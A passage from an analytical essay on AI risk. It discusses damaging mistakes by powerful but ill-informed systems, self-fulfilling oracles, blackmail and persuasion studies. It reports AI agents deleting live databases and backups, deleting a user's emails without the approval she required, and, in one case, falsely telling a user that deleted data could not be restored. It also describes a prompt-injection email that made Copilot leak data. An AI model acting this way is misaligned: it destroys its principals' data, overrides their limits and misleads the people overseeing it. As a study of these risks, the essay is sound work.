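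Knight also had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop the trading. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account filling up but could not quickly tell why. In one attempt to fix the problem without understanding its cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

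Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a disaster drill after the real market opened. The firm fixed that fault but did not look for others like it. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow and concluded that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented the later, much larger loss.

The Knight Capital case is strong evidence that a mistake can do harm faster than the people watching can stop it, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The loss fell mainly on one firm, and the trading stopped the same morning. The program was also ordinary software with hardly any skill. A more skilled system with the same information might have noticed that 19,000 trades were a lot for one small order, and stopped to ask.

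### Wiener's literal-minded machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that do exactly what people ask without knowing what those people want. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), and again in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story about a talisman that grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the firm will pay him £200.

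The talisman grants the wish exactly as the father worded it. He did not add that his son should live, because it would never have occurred to him that he had to. Wiener expected automatic machines, including those that learn, to follow instructions just as literally. He imagined one that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

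Wiener thought this was especially dangerous if a machine acts so quickly and irreversibly that people don't have the information to intervene before it finishes. In that case, he argued, they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He had brought together all four premises by 1960, although his evidence was a ghost story rather than a real accident.

Current language models fit the story less well. They have learnt from text what people value, and few would need to be told that a father wants his son alive. Whether they also care about it is a separate question. A general understanding of people also doesn't guarantee that a system knows what a particular person wants now. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence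 laboratory, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history.

### AI agents with wide permissions

In cases like this, a system's power comes from the permissions people grant it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, attributes the difference between failures to how much people let a system do on its own rather than to its capability. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what an agent with broad permissions can do by mistake.

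On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took one command and nine seconds.

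The agent could do this because it had found an access token, a kind of long-lasting password, on the disk. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that Railway's interface treated the command like one from any of a customer's automated scripts. The agent did not know that deleting the volume would affect the live system as well as the test version it was working on. The volume also held the backups.

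When asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had not read Railway's documentation. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what went on inside it. But the documentation was available, so a lack of access to information was not the main problem. An agent with access to a company's files and the whole internet would count as well informed by most standards, but it can still be ignorant of the one fact that matters. The powerful but ignorant system may therefore be less unusual than the factory system suggests, because a well-informed agent can become one, even if only for nine seconds.

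PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jacobs describes part of the data as permanently lost, but Railway later recovered the database. Before the incident, customers who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

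Out-of-date information caused a similar loss in February 2026, when an agent was moving DataTalks.Club's computer systems to new infrastructure. The agent used a file that was supposed to list everything that existed, but the file was stale, like the factory system's late stock count. When the agent ran a command to destroy what the file described, it deleted the live database and its automatic backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that the data was recovered a day later from an internal copy held by Amazon, the cloud provider.

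The same paper describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then falsely told the user that nobody could restore the data. If he had believed it, the loss could have become permanent. In both cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach.

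These owners were luckier than many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of the reports that describe its reaction, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent. Of the reports that make clear whether the owner could recover the files, 23 per cent involved a total loss and 17 per cent a partial one. People seldom report deletions they quickly reverse, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. The figures are still evidence against the idea that agents usually notice their own mistakes.

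One remedy is to require a person's approval before an agent does anything destructive. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* examines how well such a rule would have worked in real incidents. In one, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misinterpreted the shorthand for a user's home folder and deleted the folder. The rule could have made the agent show someone the exact command first. That would help only if the person spotted the error in the shorthand, and the person may be as ignorant as the agent.

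### Deceiving a powerful system

If a system acts on information it can't check, anyone who can change that information can use the system's power. A businessman who wants to get rid of a competitor's warehouse can alter the factory system's stock count so that the warehouse appears to be full of stolen explosives, and the system may then send its drones. The possible damage depends on the system's power rather than the businessman's.

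Deception also makes a second detector less effective as a safeguard. If two independent detectors each give a false alarm one night in 1,000, both will give one by chance on the same night about once in a million nights, or once in 2,700 years. But someone who forges one signal has a strong reason to forge the other on the same night.

AI agents are especially prone to this kind of mistake because they receive both instructions and data as text. An agent summarising an email may find an instruction in it to send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. If the agent can't tell that the instruction didn't come from its owner, it may obey. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data in this way without the user clicking on anything in the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records this as a demonstrated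 exploit rather than actual harm, because nobody documented any harm to customers.

A thief who hijacks a company's AI tool can use whatever access the company has given it. Often the only fact such a system lacks is who is really giving the instruction. An owner can sometimes supply that fact, for example with a digital signature that nobody else can produce. A signature does not help if the false information comes through a camera, or if the thief steals the owner's signing key. The reading system would be especially good at writing the forged message because it knows what everyone believes and whom they trust.

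### Giving machines physical force

Nobody died in any of these incidents. An armed system could do much more harm by mistake, and the US military is preparing to field many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo requires the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes building unmanned forces quickly, cheaply and on a large scale.

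The command does not exist yet. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish it under existing law, but that some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may require legislation. The Army's own plans give priority to fielding autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, including artillery, rockets and missiles, combat vehicles, and systems that find targets, according to a 1 October memo reported in Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

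These plans don't specify how much direct power the machines will have. A drone that fires only when a distant pilot presses a button has no direct power over whom it kills, because it needs the pilot's cooperation. A drone allowed to choose its own target after losing its radio link has a great deal. "Autonomous" can describe a vehicle that drives itself to the front or a gun that decides when to shoot, and only the gun clearly fits the argument about mistakes.

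War makes that argument stronger in some ways. Smoke and jamming degrade the information a weapon receives, and the enemy tries to deceive it. A weapon that waits for better information may also be destroyed, so there is a reason for it to act early that doesn't apply to the factory system. And if an army buys 10,000 drones that run the same software, one flaw may affect all of them at once, whereas 10,000 soldiers are unlikely to misread the same scene in the same way. On the other hand, the Army is buying reconnaissance systems along with the weapons, so it is trying to make its machines better informed as well as more powerful.

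### Whether people can stop a mistake

The main objection to ranking mistakes among the greatest dangers is that nothing is working against the people who try to repair the damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown as passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. An AI that seeks power over people would be trying to defeat their efforts to stop it, possibly with more intelligence than they have.

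Much of the evidence fits this objection. Railway added a delay after one bad deletion, and the Soviet military later reduced the risk of another false alarm by comparing its satellites' signals with those of a satellite in a different orbit. The deletion command and the sunlight that caused the false alarm did not adapt to these safeguards, whereas a capable adversary would study them and look for a way round them.

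However, Carlsmith's argument covers only systems with what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world represent the effects of gaining power with reasonable accuracy. This excludes very ignorant systems. He explains why an active opponent is worse than a passive hazard of similar size, but does not estimate how large a passive hazard could become if people gave a machine enough power.

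A simple formula helps to separate the replies. If a mistake does $r$ units of damage a minute, someone stops it after $T$ minutes, and nobody can undo a share $u$ of the damage, then the lasting damage is

$$L = r\,T\,u.$$

An adversary would try to increase $T$ by hiding and $u$ by destroying the backups. When a system is merely mistaken, people can often set both in advance with automatic limits, delays and copies. This advantage may not be enough.

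Speed is one reason. At Knight Capital, $r$ was about $10 million a minute, and $T$ was 45 minutes even though senior staff saw the unwanted positions when the market opened. If a system becomes ten times faster, people have to react ten times faster to keep the damage the same, but faster hardware does not speed up their reactions. Automatic limits can keep up, as long as somebody has foreseen what they should measure.

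Some mistakes are also complete before anyone can intervene. The deletion at PocketOS had finished by the time anyone there could have noticed it, so only a backup or a delay before the command took effect could have helped. Software often allows both, but no one can recall a ballistic missile in flight or reverse the deaths it causes.

Scale weakens the objection most. Replit's user and DataTalks.Club got their data back because a copy survived outside the agent's reach. A more powerful system leaves fewer places outside its reach, and an omnipotent one would leave none. Recovery also requires people who are alive and organised enough to carry it out, and humanity has no outside party to help it, as a company does when its cloud provider helps rebuild a database.

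Still, an undirected disaster would tend to leave survivors. If a mistake killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, and nothing would be hunting them, whereas a hostile system might well keep looking for them. The difference between a passive hazard and an active opponent therefore still matters a great deal for extinction, except where the mistake itself makes the system behave like an opponent.

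That can happen in two ways. If an outsider has hijacked the system, the outsider is an intelligent opponent who can repeat the deception and adapt it when people respond. A false belief can also turn the system against the people who come to correct it. If the factory system mistakes a repair crew for saboteurs, it may defend itself against them with everything it controls, even though its goals are the ones its owners gave it. Likewise, the automated gun that fires at any warm, moving shape will fire at the technician who comes to switch it off.

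## Information without power: harm through the people who listen

The reading system can't demolish a warehouse, but its answers can cause harm when people act on them. If it reports that a warehouse is empty while somebody is asleep inside, and a demolition crew believes the report, the result is the same as when the factory system sends its drones.

A rough formula shows how much the need for a reader limits the system. Suppose $N$ people receive a message, a share $a$ of them pay attention to it, a share $c$ of those act on it, and each person who acts does harm $h$. The total harm is

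$$H = N\,a\,c\,h.$$

The reading system can't raise $h$ for a given reader, no matter how well it writes. For example, a villager with a bucket can't empty a reservoir. But the system can choose its readers, and it knows who runs the dam, who is on shift tonight and what he is worried about. The operator can do harm without wanting to or knowing it.

### Plans that nobody can check

The system can most easily cause harm through people when they ask it for a plan and want to carry it out. Suppose a government asks how to prevent floods along a river, and the reading system replies with 200 changes to dams, sluices and farmland. Engineers can confirm that each change is possible, but the effect of one may depend on another. For example, opening a sluice may be harmless unless a second one upstream is open too. The 200 changes form 19,900 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, an engineer would need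 more than 3,300 hours to check them all, or nearly two years of full-time work. There are also 1.3 million groups of three. If the floods come every spring, the government will probably check a sample and trust the rest.

The plan might flood a town because the system made a mistake or, if the system is misaligned, because the flood serves its goal. In both cases the engineers have great direct power over the river but don't know that the plan would flood the town, which puts them in much the same position as the factory system. An informed but weak system can therefore do harm through people who are powerful but ignorant.

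Not every unexplained plan is dangerous. A visitor can follow directions to a station without understanding the street map, and will soon find out if the directions are wrong. People can also try part of a plan first and reverse it if it goes badly. The danger is greatest when a plan's effects appear late or all at once.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can do harm even when it is accurate, whereas a bad plan contains an error or a trap that a patient engineer could find.

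Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with £100 each. It has lent out most of the money and keeps £30,000 in cash, so it fails if customers ask for more than that in one day. On an ordinary day, 50 depositors take out their savings to spend them. On one day in fifty, a company with a separate account also withdraws £28,000 without warning, which brings the day's withdrawals to £33,000 and causes the bank to fail.

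An oracle publishes the probability $q$ that the bank will fail tomorrow, and everybody trusts it. The other 950 depositors vary in how nervous they are. A forecast of 10 per cent frightens a tenth of them into withdrawing, a forecast of 50 per cent frightens half, and so on. The number who withdraw is therefore

$$50 + 950\,q.$$

If the oracle publishes 2 per cent, 69 people withdraw a total of £6,900. The bank then fails only if the company turns up, which has a probability of 2 per cent. If the oracle publishes 100 per cent, everyone withdraws and the bank fails. These are the only two accurate forecasts. If the oracle publishes anything above about 26 per cent, more than 300 people withdraw and the bank fails, so a forecast of 50 per cent would be too low.

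More knowledge would not help the oracle choose between the two answers. Even if it knew every depositor's balance and how nervous each one was, either answer would still be true if the oracle gave it, so its choice of answer determines whether the bank survives.

Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describe the same problem with a trusted oracle that predicts share prices. They worry that rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it a reason to make the world more predictable. Suppose the bank's oracle is scored by squared error, a common way to score forecasts. A forecast of 2 per cent has an average penalty of $0.02\times0.98=0.0196$, because the company's visits remain unpredictable. A forecast of 100 per cent starts a run that makes the bank's failure certain, so its penalty is zero. An oracle that considered the effects of its forecasts and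 aimed only for the best score would therefore start the run.

Rubi and Johannes take this much further, arguing that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. This danger depends on the oracle comparing its possible answers by what they would cause. They leave open whether training would produce such an oracle. Historical records contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome, so an oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would do equally well on them.

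Keeping a forecast secret removes its influence, but self-fulfilling forecasts can still arise when there are other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody would see it, but accounts for people seeing the other's. Both can then arrive at the same self-fulfilling forecast, although neither would have done so alone.

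A forecast also has this effect only if people believe it. If fewer than about 26 per cent of the 950 depositors trusted the oracle, even a forecast of certain failure would not start a run, unless the queue outside the bank frightened the others. People usually trust a forecaster because it has often been right, so a better-informed oracle would tend to have more of this influence, even if it had never sought any.

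### Secrets as leverage

The depositors follow the oracle because they think it is in their interest. A system with private information can also make people do things they know are against their interest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, and manipulation as the kind that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Coercion instead forcibly restricts a person's choices, and blackmail is a form of it. A minister who gives the reading system a bank account to keep his letters private may be certain throughout that doing so is a terrible idea.

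Near-total information access is especially useful here. Suppose 50,000 officials control something dangerous, and 500 of them have secrets they would do almost anything to keep. A blackmailer who didn't know which 500 would have to threaten officials at random, and 99 out of 100 would have no such secret and could safely call the police. The reading system could identify the 500. As with the valves, knowledge reduces the number of attempts needed, which matters because people may switch the system off after only a few.

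Ordinary chatbots already receive a lot of private information. According to The Media Online's *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), a request for help with an essay on American fiction suggests that the user is a student, and one for a quick weeknight dinner suggests a working parent. Months of such requests add up to a detailed profile. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her burnout, bad sleep and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short-staffed and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has enough information to pick an argument that would persuade her without any threat, and it may be set up to serve the hospital's interests.

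The available evidence concerns milder uses than these. In the study described in the Media Online article, computer scientists built a chatbot that slipped personalised advertisements into its answers, and compared it with an ordinary chatbot and one that labelled its advertisements. They tested 179 people. Many said that the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and most did not recognise the manipulation. However, people's own accounts of their decisions are a poor measure of influence, and buying the wrong calorie-tracking app is a minor harm.

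Studies have reached different conclusions about how much personal information helps political messages persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. They contrast it with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study of more than 42,000 participants, which found only small effects from personalisation. But according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the larger study personalised messages using people's attitudes and demographics, which are very different from secrets such as whom someone owes money to. An experiment using real secrets would be hard to justify because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers may not inflict real harm on their participants.

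### Knowing what people like and knowing what works on them

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) use a theoretical model in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* to ask which kinds of knowledge about people are most dangerous for an AI to have. They distinguish people's preferences from their irrationalities, the ways they fail to pursue those preferences. For example, a viewer may prefer shows with good characters but still stay up until two in the morning because every episode ends on a cliff-hanger.

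In the model, a recommender picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 randomly generated ones. That is all the power it has. It scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has ten features, all numbers between 0 and 1. Five are related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to irrationalities, such as the use of cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, which describe their tastes and how susceptible they are to each trick. $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the user's preferences and the video's matching features, and $\Delta_p$ is the same distance for irrationalities. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

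$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}.$$

If all ten numbers match, the user is certain to finish. If every number is off by 0.3, each squared distance is $5\times0.09=0.45$, and the chance of finishing is $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41 per cent.

Gorman and Armstrong compare four recommenders that always pick the video the user is most likely to finish. One starts with no information about the user, another with the user's preferences, a third with the user's irrationalities, and the fourth with all ten numbers. The first three gradually learn the rest from which videos the user finishes. A fifth, aligned recommender picks the video that best fits the user's preferences. The results are averages over 150 simulated users.

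The fully informed recommender got users to finish about 77 per cent of its videos. The uninformed one started at less than 40 per cent, and the two partly informed ones fell in between and did equally well. The aligned recommender reached only about 46 per cent, because the video a user would enjoy most is often not the one they are most likely to finish. Full information roughly doubled a recommender's initial success without giving it any more direct power.

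The users did not benefit. In the model, a finished video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, and any other use of that time is worth 0. The video's value depends only on the user's preferences, and it does more harm than good if $\Delta_R^2$ is above 0.1. The fully informed recommender gave users an average value of about −2.4, compared with about +3 for the aligned one.

The loss arises because the recommender picks videos that are fairly good and fairly hard to stop watching, when the user would have been better off doing something else. A 77 per cent chance of watching means the two squared distances add up to about 0.26. Both kinds of feature count equally in the formula for watching, so preferences should account for about half of this, or 0.13. A finished video is then worth about $10-13=-3$, and since users finish 77 per cent of them, the average is close to the reported figure.

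All four recommenders that optimized for views did some harm. The one that started with only the users' preferences did the least, because its first videos suited them well, though its recommendations got worse as it learned their irrationalities. The one that started with the irrationalities exploited them fully from the first day and became less harmful as it learned what people liked.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, whatever an AI's power and knowledge, knowing people's irrationalities makes it more dangerous than knowing their values. They argue that an AI that knows only people's values must offer them a decent deal to get anything from them, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities has no deal to offer and must exploit them. They rank knowledge of people's behaviour between the two, at least for an AI with limited power.

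They also argue that an AI cannot work out people's preferences from their behavior alone. Someone who smokes every day may love smoking or may have been trying to stop for years. To tell which, an AI needs either extra assumptions about what people value or knowledge of their irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong would rather it learned values directly, because they consider knowledge of people's irrationalities the most dangerous kind.

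The model illustrates this ranking but gives it only limited support. Preferences and irrationalities have the same effect on watching, so the recommender benefits equally from knowing either. The difference in harm comes entirely from the reasonable assumption that users value only their preferences.

The symmetry also leaves out probable differences between the two kinds of knowledge. A producer can easily add a cliff-hanger to almost anything, while a good story is much harder to produce. If tricks are easier to produce than quality, knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than in the model. Gorman and Armstrong say the worst case is when irrationalities are very easy to exploit. On the other hand, users who notice the tricks may leave, which the simulated users never do.

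The value of the user's other activities matters too. If watching were worth $30-100\Delta_R^2$, every finished video would be worth 20 more. The fully informed recommender would then give users about +13 and the aligned one about +12. Tricks can leave people better off when they get them to do something much better than the alternative, such as taking their medicine.

Withholding knowledge of users' irrationalities only delays the harm, because all the recommenders that seek views learn to behave like the fully informed one. In another version of the model, the recommender learned one of the user's ten numbers whenever the user rejected a video. It started no better than the uninformed recommender but soon did nearly as well as the fully informed one. Gorman and Armstrong warn that an AI might store a great deal of data about people before it understands what the data mean, and then suddenly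 become much more influential. The reading system could be in that position, because it has billions of messages that nobody has compared.

### How well AI persuades people

In experiments with people, AI has so far persuaded more effectively with facts than with tactics that avoid them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argued against conspiracy theories. A version told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument had much less effect. Another version, which had no instruction to persuade and gave only facts and counterarguments, still reduced belief in the conspiracies by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the original.

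The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders supports this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. They did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders moved people's views about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a much larger effect than any group of human persuaders had.

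| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None required | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | The best tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

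The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and they could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short replies at a human pace. Without those limits, it produced 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

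A system with more facts can make more claims, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims also had almost no correlation with participants' impression that their partner had lied. A chatbot that invents its facts may therefore persuade people about as well as a well-informed one. So the reading system's knowledge would probably give it a smaller advantage in persuasion than in blackmail, where the secret usually has to be real.

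Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each new fact may give people another reason to agree, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, an AI can exploit an irrationality just by being informative, and Gorman and Armstrong's two kinds of knowledge become hard to separate. Obvious manipulation seems less reliable. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

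Knowing a persuader's motive seems to help people resist persuasion in some cases. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed people a card stating the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before the conversation. The chatbot was then less persuasive on all 60 policy issues, while a label had only a small effect. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Seeing the instructions may be more useful than a general warning, or people may discount a biased source more readily on matters of opinion than on whether a conspiracy happened.

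When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had faded from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about elections, since a campaign would have to keep talking to voters, but less so about the dam operator, because he only has to believe the message until he has opened the gate.

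### Persuading people against their own interest

Changing the opinion someone gives on a questionnaire is easier than getting them to do something that hurts them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think human persuaders, especially teams with simple automated tools, are already close to the limit of what is possible. If they are right, the reading system could get its readers to do little that a good con artist couldn't.

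They had already explained why many persuasion tests would not count against them. In some tests, participants give up nothing, because researchers only ask whether they believe a claim. In others, participants can give up a little, such as by donating a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

By that standard, the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not refute the prediction. The first three measured opinions. In the fourth, an AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Giving an extra 14 or 15 pence to a children's charity barely goes against anyone's self-interest.

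The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion by text, an AI should not have beaten them by such a margin. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster but say that speed makes no difference in most areas. In these conversations, the AI's main advantage seems to have been that it could write more in less time. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow that it is unclear how far their prediction should account for limited human patience. They could also reply that nobody tested a team with tools, which might have kept up with the AI. The canvassers and debaters worked alone and could not paste in prepared text.

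An experiment with a larger sum points in their favour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This doesn't contradict the £1 experiment, because giving advice is different from fundraising with instructions to get a donation.

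### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people aren't paid to have it, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

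Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument.

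Political campaigns have the same difficulty. A partner at the political firm Vector told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that its AI agents had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over one per hundred texts. If each conversation had the full 21-point effect, about 7,000 people would change their minds. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 1,000 would still hold the new view months later, or one for every 3,000 texts. Even that is probably an overestimate, since voters who answer a campaign's text may already agree with it.

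Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. AI makes persuasion cheaper, but not dramatically. He cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies carries over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it.

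The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this view but do not prove it. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million on AI-generated ads, mostly for Republicans, yet the Democrats won easily. Three networks of accounts with links to China got most of their attention from one another. But nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads, and experts told CNA that some covert operations may not have been discovered.

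An oracle would not have the campaigns' problem, because people would come to it with questions. A government that consulted the reading system every morning would give it the attention of the people with the most direct power in the country. Those officials would also raise the important subjects themselves, whereas the chatbot in the eight-week experiment depended on its users to mention an economic policy. That experiment's small effect is good evidence about casual influence on the public, but much weaker evidence about an adviser whom officials ask what to do.

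Averages can also hide the people who matter most to a threat model. Suppose one person in a thousand would do something dangerous because an AI asked. An experiment with 3,160 participants would include about three of them, far too few to affect the average, and it would identify them only if it included a dangerous request. An AI could get a dam opened by persuading one person with access to its controls, whereas a campaign needs to persuade thousands.

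## How much of the world can be known or predicted

To find the one operator who would open a dam, the reading system would have to learn things about him that he may never have written down, then predict how he would respond to its message. Skill alone isn't always enough for this, because some facts leave no record, some processes magnify errors too small to measure, and some calculations would take longer than the universe will last. Some people also change their behaviour because they know someone is trying to predict it.

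### Facts that nobody has recorded

A dam operator may know from years of practice how hard to push a lever that sticks in cold weather. If he has never mentioned it, the reading system can't look it up. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations rely on much unwritten knowledge. They also argue that finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works often requires experiments on people, and that the social costs limit how quickly anyone can run them.

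The factory system has an advantage here because it can experiment. It can pull the lever in January and see whether the gate moves, if one of its cameras points at the gate. The reading system has to wait for someone to pull the lever and write down what happened, or persuade someone to do it.

Records can also seem more informative than they are. The software company Epic made a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure partly to one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. With old records, the tool could partly rely on the doctors' conclusions, which don't exist yet for a new patient. A system that learns only from documents could make this mistake on many subjects, because people tend to write about a problem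 after they have noticed it.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Even a complete record of the present may not be precise enough to predict the future. Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. A pinball moves without friction among three round disks of radius $R$, each at least a distance $L$ from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

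Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance $b$ from its centre. It strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b=R\sin\theta$, and its direction changes by $2\theta$. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance $db$ to one side, strikes at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. The two paths then diverge at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

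$$2L\,d\theta=\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db\ \ge\ \frac{2L}{R}\,db.$$

With $R=2$ cm and $L=5$ cm, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ m, the error after 12 bounces is $5^{12}\times10^{-10}$ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk in the middle or miss it.

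A more skilled player would do no better, because the calculation is already easy. Anyone can trace the path with a ruler and compass. Better measurement helps only a little. If the initial error is $\varepsilon$, it reaches the size of a disk's radius after about

$$N=\log_5\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

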